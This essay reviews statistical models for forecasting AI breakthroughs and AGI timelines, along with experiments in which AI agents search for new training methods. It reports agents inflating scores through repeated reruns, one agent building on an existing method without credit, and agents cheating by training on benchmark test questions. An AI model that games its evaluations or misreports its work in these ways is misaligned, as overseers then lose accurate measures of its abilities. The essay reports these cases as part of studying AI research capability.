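A function that fits average progress can still give the wrong rate for decisive insights. Suppose efficiency triples every year and a decisive insight multiplies it by 77, the Transformer's estimated gain at the scale of 2017. If decisive insights come at a rate of 0.2 a year, they account for 79% of the growth on a logarithmic scale. If they come at 0.05 a year, they account for 20%, and small improvements make up the rest. The average growth and the estimate of *r* are the same in both cases, but the mean wait for a decisive insight is 5 years in the first and 20 in the second.

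The function also assumes that extra effort speeds up large and small gains equally, but a company that doubles its staff may mostly get more tuning of its existing models. The dates of AI's breakthroughs give a rough test of whether effort speeds up large gains. If effort has doubled every two years since AlexNet, three-quarters of the total since then came after 2022, so a constant rate of breakthroughs per unit of effort would make recent breakthroughs much more likely than early ones. The dates of the Transformer (2017) and large language models (2022) are about four times as probable if breakthroughs instead arrive at a constant rate per year. That favors the view that ideas are getting harder to find, but the evidence is fragile, because adding reasoning models (2024) cuts the ratio to about 1.5.

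Data on effort are most useful for setting the upper end of a forecast. Suppose a forecaster accepts the exponents of 1.40 and 1.01 and a starting rate of 0.2 a year, but thinks effort is equally likely to keep growing or to stall. The 80% interval for the wait until the next decisive insight is then about 0.6 to 100 years. Learning that effort will keep doubling every two years narrows it to 0.5–11.5 years. Companies' spending plans and hiring figures can provide some of that information years in advance.

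Even a forecaster who knew exactly how effort would change would have to estimate the starting rate from two or three events. If that rate could be anywhere from 0.07 to 0.35 insights a year, the median wait could be from 2 to 10 years.

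## Experiments in which AI systems search for new methods

Estimates of the starting rate rest on so few events partly because most failed attempts went unrecorded. Nobody knows how many people tried to replace the LSTM before 2017, or how much compute they used on ideas that failed. When an AI agent does the searching, a program can record every idea it tries, how much compute each one used and when the agent abandoned it. Experimenters can also run the same search a hundred times, which nobody can do with the history of deep learning. There are already many agent runs to study. Li and colleagues report that in mid-August 2026, OpenAI measured 3.1 agent-workdays of running time for every human workday in its research organization.

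### Rediscovering a recent training method

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes Epoch AI's test of whether agents can find an algorithmic insight. Epoch gave two models, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, 3,000 GPU-hours each (a GPU-hour is one graphics chip working for an hour) and no internet access. Each had to develop a new post-training technique that beat a strong existing baseline. Post-training improves a model that has already learned to predict text. Epoch compared their gains with those of Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent method developed by people, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the SDPO paper.

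On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain. But it slowed training down, and at equal training time the part of it that kept to the task achieved only 15%. The method also seems to be copied from earlier ones. Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

Both models inflated their results by repeating nearly identical training runs, and Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Repeating runs raises the best score by chance alone. If a method is no better than the baseline and its scores vary with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten reruns will beat the baseline by about 1.5 points on average.

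People tried an unknown number of methods, and SDPO is one that worked, so a typical human team with 3,000 GPU-hours might not have matched it either. The 15% therefore doesn't mean that Sol is 15% as good as a human researcher.

The SDPO paper was probably in the training data of two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, but both scored lower than SDPO. Astra came closest, by building on a partial reimplementation of SDPO without mentioning it. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO but abandoned it after several negative results. Its log therefore records a failure for a method that works, so failed attempts in such logs may reflect poor execution rather than bad ideas.

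### Questions without a score

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents a question to answer instead of a number to improve. They used the central questions of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, but were not yet public. One concerned the personas that language models adopt, and the other asked how to detect when the data given to a model for tables has changed in character. For each question, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model usage and extra credits for GPUs. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the agents' papers as conference reviewers, giving one 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

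The agents did all the engineering. They repaired crashing GPU machines and ran hundreds of experiments, although 9 of 11 colleagues surveyed beforehand had expected them to get stuck in a loop of errors. Their early hypotheses resembled the original researchers' first ideas, but they tested these on small or hand-picked datasets and dropped the most ambitious ones within ten hours. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after 5. AI reviewers raised many of the objections that the human experts later made, and the agents responded by adding caveats.

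Both runs ended with more than half of their model-usage budget unspent. A larger budget would probably have changed little, so compute is a poor measure of time in a statistical model of attempts like these.

Two rejections are weak evidence about the success rate. If each paper independently had a 30% chance of a weak accept or better, which was the median forecast in the survey, both would fall short 49% of the time. The graders also knew that AI had written the papers. The evidence about the kinds of failure is stronger, because a repeat of one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol and different agent software reproduced nearly all of them.

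Letting agents choose the research question as well doesn't seem to make them more original. In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026), a coding agent chose its own questions and wrote five papers. AI reviewers rated the papers' novelty low and placed them at or around workshop level, below the standard of a main conference.

Agents may still bring insights sooner even if they don't have the ideas themselves. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR found capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as before October 2025, probably mostly because AI was doing research and development. This speedup is compatible with the failures above if people choose the questions and agents do the engineering.

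### Searches with checkable answers

Agents do better when a computer can score every attempt. In March 2026 Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, released autoresearch, a loop in which an agent edits the training code of a small language model, trains it for a fixed time and keeps the change if one chosen metric improves. Fortune (2026) reported that about 20 of roughly 700 experiments in two days led to improvements, a success rate of about 3%. Critics objected that the loop resembled AutoML, the automated tuning that companies had used for years, so the 3% is a rate for small refinements.

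DeepMind's FunSearch, published in *Nature* in 2023, had a similar success rate on a harder problem. In FunSearch, a language model proposes short programs and a checker scores them. The problem was to find a large set of points in an eight-dimensional grid with no three in a line. Four of 140 runs (3%) found a set of 512 points, larger than any known before.

Training recipes for language models lie between the two. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) gave agents ten hours on one H100 chip to post-train a small model. According to Clark, in *ImportAI 449*, the best agent scored 23.2%, against 7.5% for the starting models before post-training and 51.1% for the versions produced by human teams. It closed 36% of the gap between those two scores, whereas Claude Sonnet 4.5, the best-known agent of September 2025, closed about 6%. Some agents cheated by training on the test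 questions. According to *Trend 6 — RSI for ML research itself*, the best agent, Opus 4.6, was flagged for this 12 times in 84 runs.

Agents have also beaten people at this kind of search. In an August 2026 experiment by Anthropic, agents looked for post-training methods that reduce faults such as deception. The best method outperformed ideas from experienced researchers and still worked on a model 4.5 times larger. A clear score alone does not explain this success, since SDPO's gains were measurable too. The comparison may have been easier, because the agents competed with researchers' ideas rather than a finished, proven method.

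Reports of such searches often leave out the failures. When OpenAI announced its ten mathematical results in the summer, it said each had cost less than $2,000. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) pointed out that the company had not said how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without solving them.

The search behind the Navier–Stokes proof was much larger, and OpenAI published totals that include unsuccessful work. According to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026), the search began on September 1, after OpenAI researchers heard rumors that somebody had solved two Millennium Prize problems. The company then used roughly 10,000 agents running a new internal model to work on the remaining problems. The search produced a solution to Navier–Stokes after 88 hours.

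In a statement that Willison quotes, OpenAI says its internal model produced about 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) across all the problems it attempted, including 130 billion on Navier–Stokes. At the public price of GPT-6 Astra, all of those tokens would cost $15 million, and the Navier–Stokes tokens $6.5 million. The internal model may have cost more or less to run.

If Navier–Stokes was the only problem solved in that effort, the best estimate is one solution per $15 million, more than twice the cost of the successful search alone. With only one success, the 80% range is about $6.5 million to $140 million. The rumors may also have made the search easier, since news that a famous problem has been solved suggests that current tools can solve others like it. If hints about the method also reached OpenAI, which it denies, the figure would understate the cost of finding such a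 proof from scratch.

### The rising cost of each discovery

If the easy discoveries come first, a success rate measured early in a search will overestimate the later rate. In *NOVA*, Avestimehr, Duffy and Médard (2026) derive how quickly new discoveries should become harder to make. In their model, an AI system generates candidates, a verifier accepts or rejects them, and the system retrains on the accepted ones.

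Suppose that the *k*-th easiest discovery turns up in any one attempt with a probability proportional to $1/k^{\alpha}$, where α is greater than 1. After *N* attempts, the search has typically found the discoveries whose probability is above about 1/*N*, which are roughly the first $N^{1/\alpha}$. Finding *D* discoveries therefore takes about $D^{\alpha}$ attempts, and the cumulative cost is

$$R_{\text{cum}}(D) = \Theta(c_{\text{gen}}\,D^{\alpha})$$

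where $c_{\text{gen}}$ is the cost of generating one candidate and Θ means "grows in proportion to", up to constant factors.

A search needs 100 times as much compute to make 100 discoveries as to make 10 if α is 2, and about 32 times as much if α is 1.5. If α is 2 and the yearly compute budget is fixed, a search that made ten discoveries in its first year would make about four in its second.

This law is more optimistic than the idea production function, in which each doubling of cumulative effort adds the same number of efficiency doublings. Under this law, each doubling of compute multiplies the total number of discoveries by the same factor, which is 1.41 if α is 2. The two agree only if later discoveries bring smaller gains, and the law does not describe the size of discoveries.

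The result also depends on how the system retrains. Avestimehr and colleagues assume anchoring, in which each round of retraining pulls the system back toward a fixed starting distribution. Without anchoring, the system's preference for ideas it has already found grows with each round. If each round raises the log-odds of an accepted idea over an undiscovered one by 0.1, those odds rise 148-fold after 50 rounds, and the system may never find the undiscovered idea.

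*Trend 6 — RSI for ML research itself* reports that a model trained with reinforcement learning to propose research ideas increasingly proposed the same two stock solutions. These made up 51 of 128 sampled ideas at the start and 119 of 128 after 68 rounds, so the sample could contain at most 79 distinct ideas at first and at most 11 by the end.

Verification gets harder as discoveries become rarer. Suppose a verifier accepts every true discovery and 1% of the false ones. If 10% of candidates are new and true, it accepts about 11 true ones for each false one. If only 0.1% are, it accepts about ten false ones for each true one. This problem hardly affects proofs that a computer can check step by step, but results in machine learning are noisy, as the reruns in Epoch's test showed.

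Nobody has measured α for AI research. The law also assumes a fixed starting distribution, whereas a new model can easily make discoveries that were almost out of reach for the last one. The wave of proofs in 2026 looks like such a change, and an α estimated from an older model's searches would not have predicted it.

### From logs to a success rate

A success rate per unit of compute is the number of successes *S* divided by all the compute spent, *C*, including what went into failures. If successes arrive as a Poisson process in compute, the chance of at least one success from a further amount *c* is

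$$1 - e^{-cS/C}$$

when the rate is known. FunSearch's record gives one success per 35 runs on its eight-dimensional problem. If the rate were exactly that, the 80% interval for the next success would be 4 to 81 runs. Allowing for the fact that it rests on only four successes widens the interval to about 4 to 109 runs. A company that could run 100 searches at once would probably have its answer from the first batch.

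A search that finds nothing still sets an upper limit on the rate of discovery. Epoch's two agents spent 6,000 GPU-hours without matching SDPO. If the true rate were one match per 2,000 GPU-hours, a search of that length would find no match 5% of the time, so the 95% upper limit is about that rate. At that limit, a cluster of 10,000 chips would produce five methods as good as SDPO per hour. The experiment therefore rules out very little, even assuming that both models had the same rate.

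Small numbers of runs have the same weakness. In *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming*, three models each had five runs to beat the record for training an image-recognition network quickly. Two failed every time, but a model with a 45% chance of success on each run would fail all five about 5% of the time.

Additional runs of one model add less information than independent runs would, because they tend to produce the same ideas and mistakes. If the outcomes of any two runs have a correlation of 0.1, then 140 runs provide about as much information as 9 independent ones. Different instructions could reduce the correlation. In the development runs for *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question*, changing the one or two sentences that set the research area changed the kind of research produced.

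Unpublished failures bias the reported success rate upward. A developer who submits 20 AI-written papers, each with a 10% chance of acceptance, has an 88% chance of at least one acceptance to announce. In a July note on measuring agents by what they spend, METR (2026) warns that reports of AI's contributions to research are biased toward successes. Acceptance is also noisy. Kirgis and colleagues cite experiments at NeurIPS in which a second committee would have rejected about half of the papers that the first accepted. Anyone counting successes must also decide how to treat cheating. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the result depended heavily on how METR detected and treated cheating attempts.

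The hardest step is inferring the rate of decisive insights from the gains that agents log. If 1,000 copies of Karpathy's loop ran at the pace he reported, they would find 10,000 small improvements a day. A decisive insight would then arrive every 100 days on average if one improvement in a million were decisive, and every 270 years if one in a billion were. No log so far contains a decisive insight, so that share can't yet be estimated from the logs.

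Success rates are also hard to compare across models, because a method is no longer a fair target once it appears in a model's training data. SDPO was a fair target for GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5, but it was probably in the next models' training data before Epoch finished writing up the results. Each generation needs new, unpublished targets, so a change in the measured rate could come from a better model or an easier target.

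## Forecasting models that treat discovery as repeated trials

An agent's log records every attempt, including failures. Before such logs existed, forecasters trying to predict when AGI would arrive had only a record of years without it, so they had to decide what counted as an attempt and how likely each attempt was to succeed. Most of their models forecast AGI, but the same formulas apply to the next decisive insight.

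### Counting toward a fixed total

The Median Group, a research organization, listed major technical insights in AI's history and built a model that assumes AGI needs some total number of them. According to Epoch AI's review of forecasts of advanced AI, the model fits a straight line to the running count of discoveries since 1945 that were at least as significant as the LSTM. The user guesses what share of the total researchers have already found, and the model extends the line until it reaches the total.

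If researchers have found a share *f* of the insights in *t* years at a steady pace, the time left is

$$t\,\frac{1-f}{f}$$

In 2026, 81 years after 1945, a forecaster who guesses that 50% of the needed insights have been found would expect the rest to take another 81 years. A guess of 80% gives 20 years, and 90% gives 9. A list of 40 insights would give the same dates as a list of 400, because the number of insights cancels out of the formula. The list only helps a forecaster check whether the pace was steady.

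A user can also replace the single guess with a Pareto distribution, under which the chance that the total is more than *x* times the number found is $x^{-a}$. Epoch AI summarizes the model's output as a 4% chance of AGI by 2030, 8% by 2050 and 15% by 2100, with a median after the year 3000. An exponent *a* of about 0.23, counting from 2018, comes close to all of these figures. It implies a 59% chance that AGI needs more than ten times as many insights as researchers had found by 2018, and only a 15% chance that they had found more than half of those needed. The late dates come from this pessimistic starting assumption, which the list of discoveries does not imply.

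Epoch AI notes that the straight line could be wrong in either direction. The pace will fall if researchers have picked the easy insights first, and it may rise if investment in research keeps growing. If researchers have found 80% of the total, a steady pace leaves 20 years. If the running total instead grows by 4% a year, 6 years remain, and if it grows with the square root of time, 46 years remain.

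Such alternatives would be hard to rule out from the record. If the list had 80 insights in 80 years and the rate had risen steadily from 0.7 a year to 1.3, the running total would have strayed from a straight line by at most about 6 insights. Even at a constant rate, chance typically produces a gap of 4 or 5 at the midpoint. Epoch AI's staff weighted five models of AI timelines by how much they trusted each, and gave the insights model 3% of the weight.

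### From Laplace's rule to Davidson's formula

In *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, Davidson asks what someone should believe about when AGI will arrive if they know only how much effort has gone into AI since the field's founding conference at Dartmouth in 1956, and that nobody has built AGI. This way, he avoids guessing how much of the work is done. He defines AGI as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost.

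He starts from a rule that the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace illustrated with the sunrise. Someone who has seen the sun rise on each of *N* days, and knows nothing else about the universe, should give a probability of (*N* + 1)/(*N* + 2) that it will rise tomorrow. The rule follows from treating every possible value of the unknown daily chance as equally likely at first. It has the same effect as adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record.

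By the start of 2020, AI research had gone 64 years without producing AGI, so Laplace's rule gives a 1/66 chance of AGI in the next year and a 20% chance within 16 years. For the Dartmouth researchers in 1956, the same rule gives a 50% chance of success in their first year and a 91% chance within ten. Davidson considers this absurd, because ambitious research projects rarely succeed in their first year.

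He therefore lets the forecaster choose the probability *p* that the first trial succeeds. In the version he uses most, there is still one imaginary success, but the number of imaginary failures rises from 1 to 1/*p* − 1. After *n* real failures, the chance that the next trial succeeds is 1/(1/*p* + *n*). The chance that the next *m* trials all fail is a product in which nearly every term cancels, and what remains gives

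$$P(\text{success in the next } m \text{ trials}) = \frac{m}{\frac{1}{p} - 1 + n + m}$$

With *p* = 1/300, *n* = 64 and *m* = 16, the probability is 16/(299 + 64 + 16) = 16/379, or 4.2%. Setting *p* to 1/2 gives Laplace's 20%.

| First-trial probability | Even chance of success within | Chance in the 16 years from 1956 | Chance in the 16 years from 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 1 year | 94% | 20% |
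| 1/50 | 49 years | 25% | 12% |
| 1/100 | 99 years | 14% | 8.9% |
| 1/300 | 299 years | 5.1% | 4.2% |
| 1/1000 | 999 years | 1.6% | 1.5% |

Sixty-four years of failure lowered the forecast by less than a percentage point for anyone who began with a probability of 1/300. The failures are strong evidence only against optimistic starting probabilities. Davidson concludes that the long wait for AGI does not by itself justify a very low forecast. Someone who forecasts 1% must already have expected in 1956 that AGI would take many centuries.

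The result therefore depends on *p*, and Davidson has little data for it. He lists 11 ambitious technologies that scientific fields set out to build, which took a median of 75 years. Because the list leaves out fields that failed, he lowers his estimate to a 25% chance within 100 years, which corresponds to a *p* of 1/300. He infers a *p* below 1/130 from developments that transformed work and society, and about 1/170 from mathematical conjectures, which he considers his best data but the least relevant to AGI. He calls all these arguments fairly weak and thinks others could reasonably differ from him by a factor of three or more in either direction. The base rate for conjectures also stopped holding in 2026.

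The record of years without a discovery changes the forecast much more when the event is less remote than AGI. Suppose a forecaster in 2017 thought there was an even chance of a replacement for the Transformer within ten years, so that 1/*p* − 1 is 10. The chance of one within five years was then 5/15, or 33%. After nine years without a replacement, the chance of one in the next five years is 5/24, or 21%. Forecasters who started with an even chance within 5 years or within 20 would have put the five-year chance at 50% and 20% in 2017, and would now put it at 26% and 15%, so they disagree less than before.

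### The meaning of a first trial

The probability of success on the first trial, *p*, can also describe how long the whole project should take. With one imaginary success, the chance of succeeding within the first 1/*p* − 1 trials is exactly 50%. Setting *p* to 1/300 thus gives AGI an even chance of arriving within 299 years of the start. People can debate that claim without considering the first year alone. Nobody in 1956 expected AGI in 1957, so a probability for that year may look meaningless, and a forecast based on it would then rest on an arbitrary number.

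The length of a trial doesn't matter either, as long as the forecaster keeps this median fixed. If a trial is a month, 299 years become 3,588 imaginary failures, 64 years become 768 real ones and 16 years become 192 new trials. The chance is 192/4,548, which is again 4.2%. Trial length does matter under Laplace's rule, because the rule always gives the first trial a 50% chance of success. With monthly trials, it implies a 99% chance of AGI within the first ten years.

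A related objection is that AGI probably needs several breakthroughs, so the early years had almost no chance of success, but the formula gives the first year the highest chance. Davidson tested this with models in which researchers must complete several independent tasks. He kept the chance of AGI within 100 years at about 25% and changed only the number of tasks. The chance of AGI by 2036 rose from 4.2% with one task to 5.4% with two and 6.9% with 100, because probability moved from the early years to later ones. In a version with ten steps that had to come in order, the yearly chance started far lower than in the simple model but overtook it after about 50 years.

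These models agree only because the forecaster doesn't know how many tasks remain. If the forecaster learns that both tasks were still undone in 2020, each has an 8.9% chance of completion within 16 years, and the chance of completing both is 0.8%, about a seventh of the 5.4%. Knowing how many insights are missing would change the forecast more than any other choice in the model, and users of the Median Group's model also have to guess that number.

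The starting year has a modest effect on the forecast because ancient years should count as less than full trials. People have tried to automate their work since ancient times, so the count could start in 5000 BC. When Davidson weighted each year by population, economic growth or technological progress, all the years from 5000 BC to 1956 amounted to between 139 and 220 modern ones. With *p* at 1/300, including them lowers the forecast only to about 3%. Counting every year since 5000 BC as a full failed trial would lower it to 0.22%.

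### Why faster clocks raise the forecast

Davidson's estimate doubles to 8% when he defines trials by researcher-years, because AI research has grown unusually fast. Each trial is a 1% increase in total researcher-years, so a field that grows at a constant rate goes through the same number of trials every year, as it would if he defined trials by calendar time. He assumes that AI research grows by 11% a year and a typical field by 4.3%, the average for American research since 1930.

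The field then completes about 2.5 times as many trials a year as a typical one. The 64 years to 2020 count as 159 typical years, and the next 16 count as 40. The formula gives 40/(299 + 159 + 40), or 8%. The forecast rises by a factor of less than 2.5 because the faster rate of trials adds past failures as well as future chances. At 21% annual growth, the forecast is 11%. However fast the growth, the forecast cannot exceed 16/80, or 20%, as long as the same growth rate applies to the past and the future.

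Models that count trials by compute exceed this limit partly by starting the count later. With a 1956 start, and five doublings of compute treated as equal to one doubling of researcher-years, the chance by 2036 is 7% if the largest run then costs $100 million and 13% if it costs $100 billion. Davidson raises his central figure to 15% by giving half the weight to models that start counting only when developers could afford enough compute to run a human brain for two weeks. In those models, serious attempts have barely begun, so earlier failures count for almost nothing. A forecaster of AI insights who starts the record in 2012 makes a similar choice.

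He then weights each clock by how well it predicted the past. Suppose three forecasters started with equal weight and chose first-trial probabilities of 1/10, 1/100 and 1/1000. They would have assigned probabilities of 12%, 61% and 94% to the 64 years of failure, so by 2020 their weights should be 7%, 36% and 56%. Their weighted forecast of success by 2036 is 5.4%, compared with 9.5% for a plain average.

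Davidson starts with weights of 30% on each of the three clocks and 10% on AGI being impossible. His central estimate of the probability of AGI by 2036 is then 8%, and his estimates range from 1% with cautious inputs to 18% with aggressive ones. If he assumes that AGI will not arrive by 2025, the central estimate drops to 4.6%.

### Averaging over an unknown rate

Davidson has to add an imaginary success to his model because AGI has never arrived. But the rate of decisive insights can be estimated from real cases, since there have been two in the 14 years since AlexNet, or 2/14 a year. Treating that estimate as exact underestimates the chance of a long wait.

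The correction is to average the Poisson formula over all plausible rates, weighted by how well each one explains the record. If those weights follow a gamma distribution with shape *a*, after *T* years of observation, the average is

$$P(\text{wait} > t) = \left(\frac{T}{T+t}\right)^{a}$$

The shape *a* is the number of events seen plus a small allowance for the forecaster's prior beliefs. A standard choice, named after the statistician Harold Jeffreys, adds half an event, so two events in 14 years give *a* = 2.5 and *T* = 14. The chance of waiting more than 20 years is then (14/34)^2.5, or 11%, compared with $e^{-20/7}$, or 6%, if the rate is fixed at 2/14 per year.

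| Treatment of the rate | Median wait (years) | 80% interval (years) | Chance of more than 20 years | Chance of more than 40 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 2/14 a year | 4.9 | 0.7–16 | 6% | 0.3% |
| Averaged, adding one event (*a* = 3) | 3.6 | 0.5–16 | 7% | 1.7% |
| Averaged, adding half an event (*a* = 2.5) | 4.5 | 0.6–21 | 11% | 3.4% |
| Averaged, adding nothing (*a* = 2) | 5.8 | 0.8–30 | 17% | 6.7% |

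Halving the rate from 2/14 to 1/14 raises the chance of a 20-year wait from 6% to 24%, while doubling it can lower the chance by at most 6 points, so slow rates raise the average more than fast rates lower it. The median barely moves, so a forecaster who cares only about the typical case can ignore the correction. But the correction matters to anyone planning for a 40-year wait, because the fixed rate understates that risk about tenfold. The last three rows show that the forecaster's starting opinion still matters a good deal after two events.

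The same formula gives Davidson's result. His one imaginary success makes *a* equal to 1, and the 299 imaginary and 64 real failures make *T* equal to 363. The Median Group's Pareto version also has this form, with *a* near 0.23 and *T* at 73 years. The two models give almost the same chance of AGI within their first 20 years, about 5%, although their builders reasoned differently. When *a* is 1 or less, the tail is so heavy that the expected wait is infinite, so neither model gives a meaningful average date.

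With *a* at 2.5, the chance of another decisive insight within five years is 53%. If one arrived tomorrow, the chance of yet another within five years would rise to 66%. If none arrived in the next five years, the chance of one in the five years after that would be 44%.

The formula also assumes that another decisive insight exists. Davidson gave impossibility a 10% weight, and doing the same here would raise the chance of waiting more than 20 years from 11% to 20%. For long waits, that assumption affects the result more than switching from a fixed rate to an averaged one.

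### When each insight speeds up the next

All these models assume a constant chance of success per trial. Li and colleagues drop that assumption. In their random version of the idea production function, when research is fully automated, each improvement multiplies efficiency by a fixed factor 1 + *h*, and the arrival rate scales with efficiency raised to the power η − β.

Every insight therefore multiplies the mean wait for the next one by

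$$q = (1+h)^{-(\eta-\beta)}$$

The mean waits form a geometric series. If the first is $w$, they add up to $w/(1-q)$, provided that *q* is below 1, which requires η to be larger than β, or equivalently *r* to be above 1. Infinitely many insights then arrive in a finite time, which is the explosion. At *r* = 1 the waits stay the same length on average and progress is steadily exponential, and when *r* is below 1 the waits lengthen. Randomness changes only the date of an explosion. Li and colleagues prove that in their model an explosion is certain when *r* is above 1 and impossible otherwise, as long as the improvements are positive and drawn independently from the same distribution.

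If the exponents are 1.40 and 1.01, each insight doubles efficiency, and the first insight takes 4.5 months on average, the explosion comes after 19 months on average, with a 90% range of 9.7 to 31.9 months. After nine doublings, the expected time left is 1.7 months, with a 90% range of 0.85 to 2.8 months. The range is much narrower in months but unchanged relative to the mean, because each insight returns the process to the same situation with all future waits shortened by the same factor.

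For an observer who tries to detect the acceleration from the gaps between insights, with a 5% chance of error in either direction, Li and colleagues derive an approximate minimum number of insights:

$$n \approx \frac{3.19}{\left[(\eta-\beta)\ln(1+h)\right]^{2/3}}$$

This gives about 29 insights when each one improves efficiency by 10%, and about 8 when each one doubles it. The exact minimums are 30 and 9. The 10% case needs more than the 15 insights that are enough when each one raises the rate itself by 10%, because a 10% gain in efficiency raises the rate by only 3.8%.

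| Gain per insight | 90% range for the explosion (months) | Insights needed to detect acceleration | Expected time until detection (months) | Expected time left (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 15.5–17.9 | 130 | 6.6 | 10.1 |
| 10% | 13.4–21.0 | 30 | 11.4 | 5.6 |
| 2× | 9.7–31.9 | 9 | 17.3 | 1.7 |
| 10× | 6.9–57.0 | 5 | 24.9 | 0.3 |

An observer who counts large insights needs the fewest observations to confirm an acceleration but gets the least warning, because each insight takes so long to arrive. If decisive insights drive progress, an observer who counts only those would confirm the acceleration when it was nearly over. Small efficiency gains would be a better early signal, provided that they speed up at the same time.

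These are also best cases, because they assume an ideal observer. Li and colleagues suggest, without proof, that an observer who didn't know the starting rate would need about 1.6 times as many insights. If the acceleration could be arbitrarily weak, no fixed number would be enough.

Li and colleagues illustrate the effect of not knowing *r* with a published 90% interval of 0.73 to 2.09, which implies a 74% chance that *r* is above 1. If it is, the smooth version of their equation gives a median wait of 17 months until the explosion, with a 15% chance of waiting more than five years and a 7% chance of more than ten. When *r* is known and insights are doubling-sized, the chance of waiting more than 32 months is only 5%.

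The explosion happens only if improvements take effect at once, but training runs take months. In a version of the equation where better AI systems join the research after a fixed delay, efficiency never becomes infinite, however short the delay. Growth is still extremely fast. With a three-month delay and *r* at 1.386, the logarithm of efficiency would double about every six months.

Li and colleagues warn that none of these numbers is an empirical forecast of AI development. Their model leaves out compute and data, and nobody has measured the size of an "idea" in the sense the model requires. They open with a cautionary example from 1960, when Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot fitted the same kind of explosive curve to two thousand years of world population. The curve predicted an infinite population on Friday, November 13, 2026, which did not happen.

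The feedback has little effect on when the next decisive insight arrives. In the model, the wait for that insight is the same as in an ordinary Poisson process at the current rate, and only later waits get shorter. The feedback would bring the next insight forward only if smaller improvements raised the rate in the meantime, which is plausible if AI agents are already speeding up engineering.

### Judgment-based forecasts and later events

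People who forecast AGI by judgment rather than by formula mostly gave earlier dates than the trial models. Epoch AI's review compares the two kinds of forecast in a table, which also includes Ajeya Cotra's biological anchors model. That model estimates how much compute it would take to train a system comparable to the human brain and when developers could afford it. Epoch AI filled in some of the table's values by fitting curves, and the forecasts use somewhat different definitions of AGI.

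| Forecast | Chance by 2030 | Chance by 2050 | Median year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median Group's insights model | 4% | 8% | after 3000 |
| Davidson's trials model | 6% | 11% | after 2100 |
| Biological anchors | 8% | 47% | 2052 |
| Survey of 738 AI researchers (2022) | 12% | 40% | 2059 |
| Samotsvety, a team of forecasters with strong records | 28% | 60% | 2043 |
| Metaculus users (October 2022) | 29% | 63% | 2039 |

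The three models give similar probabilities of AGI by 2030. By 2050 the biological anchors model gives a much higher probability, because a forecaster who names a sufficient amount of compute can estimate when the field will reach it, while the trial models have no such endpoint. Epoch AI suggests that the trial models' long tails represent futures in which AGI needs several unforeseen breakthroughs. It thinks most of the judgment forecasters were extrapolating recent progress in machine learning and the growth of research inputs, which would explain much of the gap.

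The judgment forecasts aren't independent of the models. Cotra revised the inputs to her model to produce her later forecast, with a median of 2040, and Holden Karnofsky, then a co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, drew on several of the models for his median of 2060. Their agreement on mid-century dates is therefore weaker evidence for those dates than the number of forecasters suggests. Only 17% of the researchers who received the survey answered it, and they may have expected AGI sooner than those who did not.

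Forecasts that name an endpoint can still vary widely. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), the roboticist Hans Moravec predicted in 1988, by comparing computers with the brain's processing speed, that AGI would arrive in 2010. In 1999 he moved the date to 2040. Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg used the same method around 2000 and arrived at the late 2020s. These dates differ by up to 30 years because they depend on assumptions about how much computation the brain performs and how quickly computers would catch up.

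Since 2022 the judgment forecasts and the trial models have moved in opposite directions. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, reported in 2026 that its members had shifted toward shorter timelines in the three months since it published its model. Its director, Daniel Kokotajlo, had moved his median for an AI that can fully automate coding to a date earlier than late 2029. A 2026 forecast on the blog Astral Codex Ten gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2027, defined as AI able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. In Davidson's calendar version, every year without AGI lowers the chance that it arrives by 2036. The forecast started at 16/379, and the numerator falls by one each year while the denominator stays the same, so by the end of 2026 the forecast is 9/379, or 2.4%.

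The formula behaves this way because its only evidence is that AGI has not arrived. A year that produced a model able to hold a conversation, work for hours on a software task or prove the Riemann hypothesis would count as a failed trial, just like any year before 1970. Davidson excluded such evidence deliberately. He meant the result as a starting point for readers to adjust, and he warned that its near-term figures were probably too high because the AI systems of the time were so far from AGI. Six years later, the same omission probably makes those figures too low.

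The compute version has also become outdated quickly. In his lower scenario, the largest training run of 2036 uses about 2,200 times as much compute as GPT-3, the large language model that OpenAI released in 2020. At the 5× annual growth given in the 2026 safety report, training compute would have increased that much in less than five years. A forecaster who used his compute clock with his lower spending assumption would have spread about five years of trials over sixteen years.

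Events since then don't settle which kind of forecast was better. AGI in Davidson's sense has not arrived, but the judgment forecasters also thought it would probably take longer than this. The comparison will be more informative by 2030. Samotsvety's probability of AGI by then was 28% and the trial models' was about 5%, so its arrival would favor Samotsvety by about six to one, while its absence would favor the models by only about 1.3 to one. Judgment can also err on the late side, as it did with the Riemann hypothesis.

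The formula can at least show how strong a forecaster must consider the evidence from recent progress. Someone who starts from 2.4% and ends at a 50% chance of AGI by 2036 has multiplied the odds by about 41. That is reasonable only if the progress since 2020 was about 41 times as likely in a world where AGI arrives by 2036 as in one where it doesn't. For someone who starts from Davidson's 4.6%, which covers all his clocks, the factor is about 21.
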